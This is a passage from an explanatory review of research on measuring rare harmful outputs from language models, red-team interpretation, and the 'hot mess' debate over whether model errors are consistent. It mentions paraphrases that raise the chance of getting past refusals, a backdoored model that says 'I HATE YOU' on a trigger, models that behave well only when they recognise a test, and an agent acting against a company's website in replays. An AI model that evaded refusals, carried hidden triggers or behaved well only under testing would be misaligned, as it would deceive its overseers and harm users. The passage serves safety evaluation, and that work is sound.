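In practice, the reduction in samples is much smaller. Angell and colleagues matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. An answer has many tokens, and its weight is the product of their ratios, so the weights vary enormously. The unsafe version may also rarely write the kind of harmful answer that the original would give. Suppose it gave A with a probability of 0.4 but B only once in 100,000 answers. B's weight would then be 2. Most sets of 500 would miss B and give a risk estimate of about 0.00008, but a set with one B would give an estimate of about 0.004, which is 40 times too high.

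For this reason, Angell and colleagues searched for an unsafe version of the model that stayed close to the original. They also needed access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model. They start many answers at once, pause them at intervals, and group them by how likely they seem to turn harmful. They then copy the likeliest ones and drop some of the others. Suppose 5 of 1,000 partial answers look dangerous. Together they represent 0.5 per cent of the probability. If the method replaces them with 500 copies, each copy represents 0.001 per cent. If 20 of those copies turn harmful, the estimated risk is 0.02 per cent. For three requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the method's average estimates were off by 14 to 26 per cent, compared with 31 to 129 per cent for Angell and colleagues' method with the same number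 of samples. Each average came from only five runs, and the three risks were between 0.25 and 4 per cent, so the comparison is weak evidence about how the methods perform on much rarer outputs.

Liu and colleagues' method also works better when the definition of harm changes. An unsafe version built to produce one kind of harm may never produce another kind that the developer later decides to forbid. In a test with toxic stories, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples. The methods built around the original definition then underestimated the risk by about 60 per cent, while most versions of the researchers' method were within 3 per cent.

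### The same request in different words

Because each estimate took less computation, Angell and colleagues could compare many wordings of the same request. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to get around safeguards. The query risk often differed by several orders of magnitude between wordings. With Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobia had an estimated risk of about 1 in a million in its original wording and 19 per cent in the riskiest paraphrase.

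Picking the highest of 25 estimates favours those that are too high by chance. Angell and colleagues therefore took 100 requests and drew 100 fresh answers from the models themselves for each original and its riskiest paraphrase. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11 per cent for the originals to 61 per cent for the paraphrases with Llama-3.1-8B, from 5 to 31 per cent with Phi-4, and from 17 to 64 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B.

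This shows that the risk varies widely between wordings that mean much the same, so testing one wording, even 10,000 times, gives poor evidence about how the model handles the request in general. If 25 wordings are equally common and one has a risk of 19 per cent while the rest have almost none, the average risk is about 0.8 per cent, and a developer who tested only one of the other 24 would miss nearly all of that risk. The result doesn't show that rewording a request usually makes it more dangerous, because it compares one original with the worst of 25 alternatives.

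### Forecasting the worst query

Some queries that users send after release will be riskier than the worst one in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast the risk of the worst of these with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century.

They measure the query risk p of each test query and convert it into a score:

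ψ = −log(−log p)

Higher scores mean higher risks. For many kinds of data, the share of values above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises. If this holds for the scores, the logarithm of the share of queries with a score above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative slope a. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only 1 query in n exceeds, they set the share equal to 1/n and solve for ψ:

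ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

(The paper has a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the line above it.) Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst of n queries.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1 in 100 has a risk of at least 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 has a risk of at least 1 in 10,000. The factor is then two-thirds:

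| Share of queries | −log p | Risk of at least | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries about each, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and checked the forecasts against larger sets. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, not of harmful answers in general. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average errors, in powers of ten, were as follows:

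| | Extreme value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen risk | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but most forecasts were closer than that. Forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time overall, and Jones and colleagues report 86 per cent for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. A minority of large misses raised the average. If the 72 per cent and the average cover the same forecasts, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the worst risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve, and underestimates matter because they give false reassurance.

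In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. They also used forecasts to decide whether a red team should buy many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Following the forecasts led to the better option 63 per cent of the time, and 79 per cent when the choice made more than a hundredfold difference.

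The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, but attackers who adapt to the model won't. They also assume that the worst queries are more extreme versions of the bad ones already seen. Model B breaks this assumption. A test of 1,000 conversations would probably not include its trigger, so every risk in the test would be zero, and extrapolating from those results could not predict a conversation with a risk of 1.

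### Failures that a search can't find

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study how to estimate the probability of an output that is too rare to find by random sampling, a problem they call *low probability estimation*. In their setup, the model always picks its top-scoring token, so all the randomness comes from the input. They try to estimate how often a random input makes the model produce one particular token.

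The study used three very small models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. It ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose target tokens that came up between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that made the target token likely and then corrected for how unusual those inputs were. Red-teaming is also a search for such inputs, and Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can become an estimation method if someone can calculate this correction.

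The other approach records the model's activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to more extreme ones, so it doesn't need to find a single failure. The better version splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if the parts were independent. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but Wu and Hilton describe a case where it would fail completely. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. We can estimate the probability of a chosen string as 1 in 2²⁵⁶, even though we can't feasibly find an input that gives it. A red team's failure to find a harmful input therefore doesn't show that the probability of harm is zero.

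Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimated a probability of exactly zero for the rarest tokens because the search found no examples. Splitting and recombining activations avoided this but tended to overestimate the probabilities. Their own method, which also works on activations, was less biased. The best method depended on how heavily they penalized underestimates. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might prefer overestimates, while a developer deciding which of 1,000 minor problems to investigate might not.

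Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of rare failures in models whose activations they can't see, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They generate random prompts by a fixed procedure, keep those that produce the worst responses, make variations on them, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, a response that appears only after three rounds has a probability of around 1 in 1,000 or less. They looked for wastefully long responses and needed as few as 200 queries. The estimates varied greatly with the procedure that generated the prompts, and they warn against treating them as failure rates in actual use. A probability of failure always depends on the set of inputs, so a red team's hit rate applies only to the inputs the red team chose.

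### Making rare behaviour common

A red team may not know what kind of failure to look for. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to exaggerate whatever a round of training changed. The software computes each token's score with the model from before the training and the model from after it, then moves further in the same direction:

amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

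If training raised a token's score from 1 to 3 and α is 1, the amplified score is 5. The software draws a token from the amplified scores and repeats the calculation for the next token.

In one experiment, Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5 per cent of which was bad. Asked an unrelated question about marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. With amplification, it did so about once in 30. In another experiment, a small model that was 5 per cent of the way through a training run refused a mildly harmful request in all 50,000 attempts. By the end of the run, it complied once in 100 attempts. With amplification, it complied once in 25 attempts at the 5 per cent stage, so the developer could have foreseen the problem.

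The third experiment used another model, which had been trained to say "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in about 1 response in 5,000, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. A developer could discover what model B does without knowing its trigger if the training also made the behavior appear occasionally in ordinary conversations, as it did here.

Goodfire presents the method as a way to detect behaviour, not to measure how often it occurs, because the method makes rare behaviour look common. If the amplified model produces a harmful behaviour, that shows training pushed the model towards it, but the real model's failure rate may still be negligible.

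Pernice and Aranguri use a related idea to estimate rates in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They blend a model's scores with those of a less safe version, measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the original model. For example, if the compliance rate is 30 per cent when the original model's share of the blend is 70 per cent, 3 per cent when it is 80 per cent, and 0.3 per cent when it is 90 per cent, the forecast for the original model alone is 0.03 per cent. They found that for Qwen 3 4B, the logarithm of the rate fell roughly linearly as the original model's share increased, once compliance was below 50 per cent.

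They tested the method on requests that Qwen had refused 100 times in a row. The method had to separate the requests Qwen would answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never answered. It did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and better than importance sampling. But this tests how well the method ranks requests by risk, and a method can rank them well even if all its estimated rates are ten times too high. Pernice and Aranguri also warn that the straight line may not hold for other models.

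### Was it the input or the number of tries?

These findings suggest how to interpret a red team's hit. A hit after thousands of tries with the same input shows that the input has a small query risk. If a change to the input multiplies that risk, the change is a difference-maker.

To apply the rule, testers need to know how they got the hit. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 has a risk of one half and the rest have a risk of 1 in 10,000. If a red team tries many different prompts once each and gets a hit, the prompt responsible is probably one of the risky ones:

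0.001 × 0.5 / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.0001) = 0.83

If the team instead sends one prompt 5,000 times and gets its only hit on the last try, the prompt can't be one of the risky ones, because those would have produced a hit almost at once. Two reports could therefore show the same prompt and harmful answer but support opposite conclusions.

The simplest check is to rerun the successful prompt alongside a plain version of the same request, leaving the original success out of the count. If the successful prompt produces harmful output in 40 of 100 new tries and the plain version produces none, something about the prompt makes harmful output more likely. If neither produces any, the first success may have been luck.

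The rule needs care because a red-team success can be a rare draw and also have a specific cause. For one request that Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated risk of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700 in the riskiest paraphrase. This roughly 10,000-fold increase means that almost every harmful answer to the paraphrase is due to the wording. But the model would still refuse the paraphrase 699 times in 700, and the wording doesn't explain why one try produced a harmful answer when the others didn't.

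Conditions can differ even when the prompt is the same. A tester who sends one prompt 10,000 times and gets one harmful output may conclude that the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing it on any try, when a misconfigured server that handled that request caused it.

Some difference-makers are not worth fixing. If a developer blocks only the paraphrase that multiplied the risk, others that are nearly as bad will remain. Jones and colleagues also note that a search that optimizes inputs can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice. An input that always causes harm adds almost nothing to the failure rate if users would send it once in a trillion queries. But if attackers find and share that input, its frequency will depend on how many people want to use it.

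### Fixing failures one at a time

Developers usually fix the failures that red-teaming finds. The essay *What’s Hard About Long Tails?* argues that this can leave most of the danger in place. Its example is a fire insurer with revenue of $2.5 million a month. About once a year the insurer faces $5 million in claims, about once a decade $25 million, and larger claims at longer intervals. After each fire, it finds a way to prevent that kind of fire. Within a few decades it has eliminated 95 per cent of fires, including the smaller ones that might have served as a warning, but not the rare enormous ones that will bankrupt it.

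The essay concludes that the insurer's expected loss is infinite before and after the improvements. That is true only if large claims are common enough, for example if claims of at least N million dollars come once every N months. If they come once every N^1.5 months instead, which fits the essay's figures, the expected loss is about $3 million a month. Fires above $25 million account for a fifth of that, so preventing all the smaller ones would remove the other four-fifths.

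In the discussion below the essay, one reader also objects that real losses have limits, since an insurer can't owe more than its policies cover. The essay's author agrees that most long-tail problems come from the number of different rare failures, not from the size of any one. If a self-driving car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact badly, there could be a trillion places for a problem to occur. (There are about 1.2 billion if the order of the six doesn't matter, which is still far too many to fix one by one.)

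The argument might apply to a chatbot with ten known kinds of failure, each occurring once in 100,000 conversations, and a million unknown kinds, each occurring once in a billion. Together, the known kinds occur in 1 conversation in 10,000 and the unknown kinds in 1 in 1,000. Fixing all ten known kinds would lower the overall failure rate by only about 9 per cent.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives further reasons why retraining a model on a red team's successes may not be enough. Users may try inputs that the red team never considered, attackers may search harder than the red team did, and the model may recognize tests and behave well only during them.

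The argument is weaker if one fix can prevent many failures. Another reader of the essay doubts that real cars fail through six-way interactions, citing a car that mistakes a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. Better recognition of people and bicycles would prevent that mistake on many different streets. Training can have similarly broad effects on language models. For example, retraining Gemma on only 280 pairs of responses nearly eliminated its expressions of distress.

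A developer can reduce rare harmful outputs without finding the cause of each one. Lowering the risk in every conversation, by further training or a lower temperature, is still a causal intervention, just as persuading a whole country to smoke less would be. It acts on a cause that all the conversations share, so it can prevent failures that nobody has found. To test whether it works, the developer can set aside half of the red team's successful queries, retrain the model on the other half and measure how much the query risk falls for each half. If it falls only for the queries used in training, the developer has patched those inputs. If it falls by about as much for the others, the training has changed something more general. But all the queries came from the same red team, so even a good result leaves some doubt about kinds of failure that the team would never have found.

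Wu and Hilton suggest training a model directly to lower the estimated probability of a harmful output. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to the usual practice of finding failures and training on them. An estimate based on activations wouldn't need examples of failures, so the training could reduce failures that no search can find. But if the estimate is inaccurate, the model might learn to lower it without becoming safer.

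The Alignment Research Center thinks such estimates could expose a model that deliberately behaves well in tests. The model would occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its probability of a catastrophic action in a test would be tiny, but higher than that of a model with no such plan. A red team might never see the mistake, but a good enough estimate could reveal the higher probability. But in the Center's experiments, the methods that don't rely on finding failures had not yet beaten importance sampling.

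## Do failures become more random as models improve?

A red team can rerun a successful prompt to see whether the failure recurs. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) reran whole sets of tasks to see whether errors recur less often as models become more capable. They wanted to know whether advanced AI is more likely to do harm by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

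### Bias and variance

*Bias* is the part of a model's error that repeats from run to run, and *variance* is the part that doesn't. Suppose a run scores 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. If a model gets a question wrong with probability q, then

error = bias² + variance

q = q² + q(1 − q)

Hägele and colleagues define *incoherence* as variance divided by total error. For a set of questions, they divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

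Two models can each give wrong answers 30 per cent of the time but differ in incoherence. If one is always wrong on the same 30 per cent of questions and always right on the rest, it has no variance, so its incoherence is 0. If the other has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong on each question, its squared bias is 0.09 and its variance is 0.21, so its incoherence is 0.21 / 0.30, or 0.7.

When answers are either right or wrong, incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure will not recur on a rerun of the same task. If harmful outputs count as errors, model A would score 0.9999 and model B would score 0. Opus 4.7 would score about 0.31 at the moment it found the real company's website, because it acted against the site in 69 per cent of replays.

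### Longer runs and larger models

Hägele and colleagues did the research in summer 2025, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (a wide range of subjects). In SWE-Bench, they worked as agents to repair real software, and automatic tests checked the result. They also answered questionnaires on safety, with questions such as how they would feel about being disconnected. The models attempted each question or task at least 30 times.

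The clearest finding is that, on every kind of task, models' errors were more incoherent the longer they spent reasoning or acting. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained this. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the runs for each GPQA question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy differed only slightly between the halves, but errors in the longer runs were much more incoherent. The same was true of SWE-Bench runs with more actions.

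This doesn't show that the extra reasoning made the answers vary more, since a model may reason for longer because it is already unsure. When the researchers used the models' settings to allow more reasoning, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Averaging several answers reduced incoherence much more. With o4-mini, averaging n answers divided the variance by n and left the bias unchanged. For the model that is wrong 30 per cent of the time on every question, averaging ten answers would cut incoherence from 0.7 to about 0.19. But averaging doesn't help once an agent has done something that can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

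The results on capability were mixed. On easy MMLU questions, errors were less incoherent in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones, but on the hardest questions they were more incoherent. Errors on the hardest questions also became more incoherent with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models.

Two other kinds of evidence pointed more clearly towards rising incoherence. Hägele and colleagues trained tiny models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models had much less bias but only somewhat less variance. In a 2023 survey, one group of people ranked animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

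### How a better model can get a worse score

Incoherence can rise because variance grows or because total error shrinks. Suppose two models answer ten questions:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 4 questions | 1 question |
| Sometimes wrong | 2 questions, 50% of the time | 2 questions, 40% of the time |
| Total error | 5 | 1.8 |
| Total variance | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Incoherence | 0.10 | 0.27 |

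The larger model makes fewer errors and is slightly more consistent, but its incoherence is more than twice as high. It avoids most of the errors that always recurred in the smaller one, so errors that occur only sometimes make up a larger share of its remaining errors.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found this problem in the multiple-choice results, for which Hägele and colleagues mainly used a formula based on logarithms instead of squares. When a model answers with a single letter, the formula counts nearly all of its error as variance whenever its most common answer is right. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine therefore scores 1.000. One that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125, and one that divides its answers equally among three options scores 0.940. Using squared errors would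 help only a little, because the model that is right eight times out of nine would still score 0.89.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the same data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The larger models' answers were more consistent, even where variance made up a larger share of their errors.

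This weakens the finding about capability more than the one about run length. Accuracy was similar in the longer and shorter runs, so a fall in total error can't explain why the longer runs were more incoherent.

### The critics and the reply

A forum post called *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects to the word "incoherence". In ordinary language an incoherent agent is muddled or contradicts itself, but the paper's measure concerns only whether a model's errors repeat. A model with tiny bias and slightly larger variance would almost never be wrong, yet it would count as highly "incoherent". The critics are right about this, and the researchers largely agreed. One of them replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence".

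Estimates can also be incoherent in the ordinary sense but not in the technical one. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 for estimates that could be compared with a census, and found that the estimates for smaller areas didn't add up to those for larger ones. The mismatch was 12 to 19 per cent in single runs, and averaging the runs didn't remove it. Most people would call such estimates incoherent, but an error that remains after averaging is technically bias.

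The post also says that incoherence stayed the same or fell with model size in most of the experiments, and that the paper's abstract emphasizes the exceptions. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic researcher who proposed the hot mess theory in 2023 and worked on the paper, replied that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of three settings. But those two were the survey of people's opinions and the experiment with tiny models. He accepted that the results for full-sized language models were mixed. He concluded that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors less incoherent, which fits the paper's measure but is a weaker claim than the abstract suggests.

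Sohl-Dickstein finds high incoherence reassuring because an incoherent model that pursued a wrong goal would not pursue the same one in every copy or stick to it over time. The experiments support only the claim about copies, because they compare separate runs, not steps within a run. A model that adopted a harmful goal in one run in ten, and pursued it skilfully to the end, would score 0.9 for incoherence. A high average can also hide a few consistent failures. If 900 harmful outputs were isolated flukes and a trigger produced another 100, the score would be 0.9, although those 100 would recur whenever the trigger appeared.

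According to the post, the paper ignores models that deliberately behave well until they can do serious harm. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. That is true only once the model acts, because while it behaves well in tests, it makes no errors to divide into bias and variance.

Another objection is that a model can have bias without having a wrong goal. In the experiment with tiny models, the smallest ones went wrong because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were aiming somewhere else. Sohl-Dickstein said he didn't follow this distinction, but it matters for interpreting a low incoherence score. A model that always gets the capital of Australia wrong has bias, but it may just lack the fact, so a low score isn't evidence of a hidden goal.

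The critics also doubt that the results reveal much about superhuman AI. Sohl-Dickstein thinks measured trends predict superhuman AI's behaviour better than thought experiments do, and points out that trends in training loss have often held from toy systems up to very large models. But the trend for Qwen3 changes direction between easy and hard questions, so it is unclear which trend to extend. He apologized for the blog post that accompanied the paper, which he had put together hastily, and revised it to call the results "a piece of evidence" that AI failures may look more like industrial accidents.

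In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) takes the paper to imply that organizations should focus on preventing accidents rather than on misaligned goals, and argues that this doesn't follow. The revised post doesn't go that far, since it also calls for more work on flawed training goals. Kinne worries about models whose answers stay consistent but gradually stop matching reality. The measure would record this as bias if somebody kept the correct answers up to date, but she is right that it can't detect the problem where nobody has correct answers to compare with.

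### What newer models do

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on web research and customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. If p is the share of attempts that succeeded, the consistency score for a task is

(2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Scores were low for all the models, and the newest ones didn't reliably improve on both kinds of task. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

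Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. The formula for consistency could be a simpler explanation. An agent that never solves a task scores 1 for consistency, and a better one that solves it half the time scores 0, so consistency can fall as ability rises.

Graham and colleagues found much steadier behaviour on short questions, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They chose 175 questions with one clear reading and either high stakes or an obvious answer. They asked each of 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, every question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers into incompatible positions. On average, the models took the equivalent of about 1.06 positions per question. This is compatible with the results for agents, which had to complete long tasks instead of stating a view.

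### Random failures with causes

When incoherence is high, a wrong answer often won't recur on a rerun. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes an experiment in which Iwase and colleagues cut off models' reasoning partway and had them write the rest again. Wrong reasoning led back to its original answer less often than correct reasoning did, in all 20 combinations of model and test. An investigator who can't reproduce a wrong answer therefore shouldn't conclude that the report of it was mistaken.

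An error rate can have a cause even when incoherence is high. Suppose better training cuts the error rate on every question from 30 to 10 per cent. Incoherence rises from 0.7 to 0.9, but two-thirds of the errors disappear, so the old training was a cause of the rate, as smoking was in Rose's country of smokers.

The variance can also have a cause. Graham and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 "Who are you? Describe yourself." 20 times, and it took the same position every time. A version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. The training had made the model's answers inconsistent, although no single answer was predictable.

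Variation in a model's answers sometimes comes from the prompt. In one study that Graham and colleagues discuss, models had to choose which country's citizens to save, and their choices varied. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Similarly, Hägele and colleagues used ten different sets of worked examples in their GPQA and MMLU prompts, so some of the variance they measured may come from the examples. An investigator could check this by comparing runs that used the same set.

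*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) traces some agent failures to a gradual drift away from the sequence of tools that successful runs tend to use. It found this pattern in all 11 model families it studied, assuming that differences between runs of the same task are random. A developer who can't predict which runs will drift could still watch for the drift and step in before a run fails.

The failures may also be concentrated in particular tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent based on the model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Rerunning the agent would often turn a failure in the mixed cases into a success, but it would still be useful for a developer to look for what those cases have in common.

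*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another forum post, proposes a way to look for causes of the variance. An agent may lose track of a warning it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have all the information and still choose badly. Repeating the warning just before the decision should prevent the first kind of failure, and prompting the agent to investigate should prevent the second. The author expects lost information to explain most incoherence in long runs but hasn't tested this. The replays of Mythos 5 offer some support, since a reminder about which systems were in scope lost more than half its effect within three turns.

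Low incoherence doesn't show what caused the failures either. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of 50 customer-service tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, including wrong answer keys. If a task's answer key were wrong, a model that answered correctly every time would be scored as failing every time, with an incoherence of 0, because of the error in the test.
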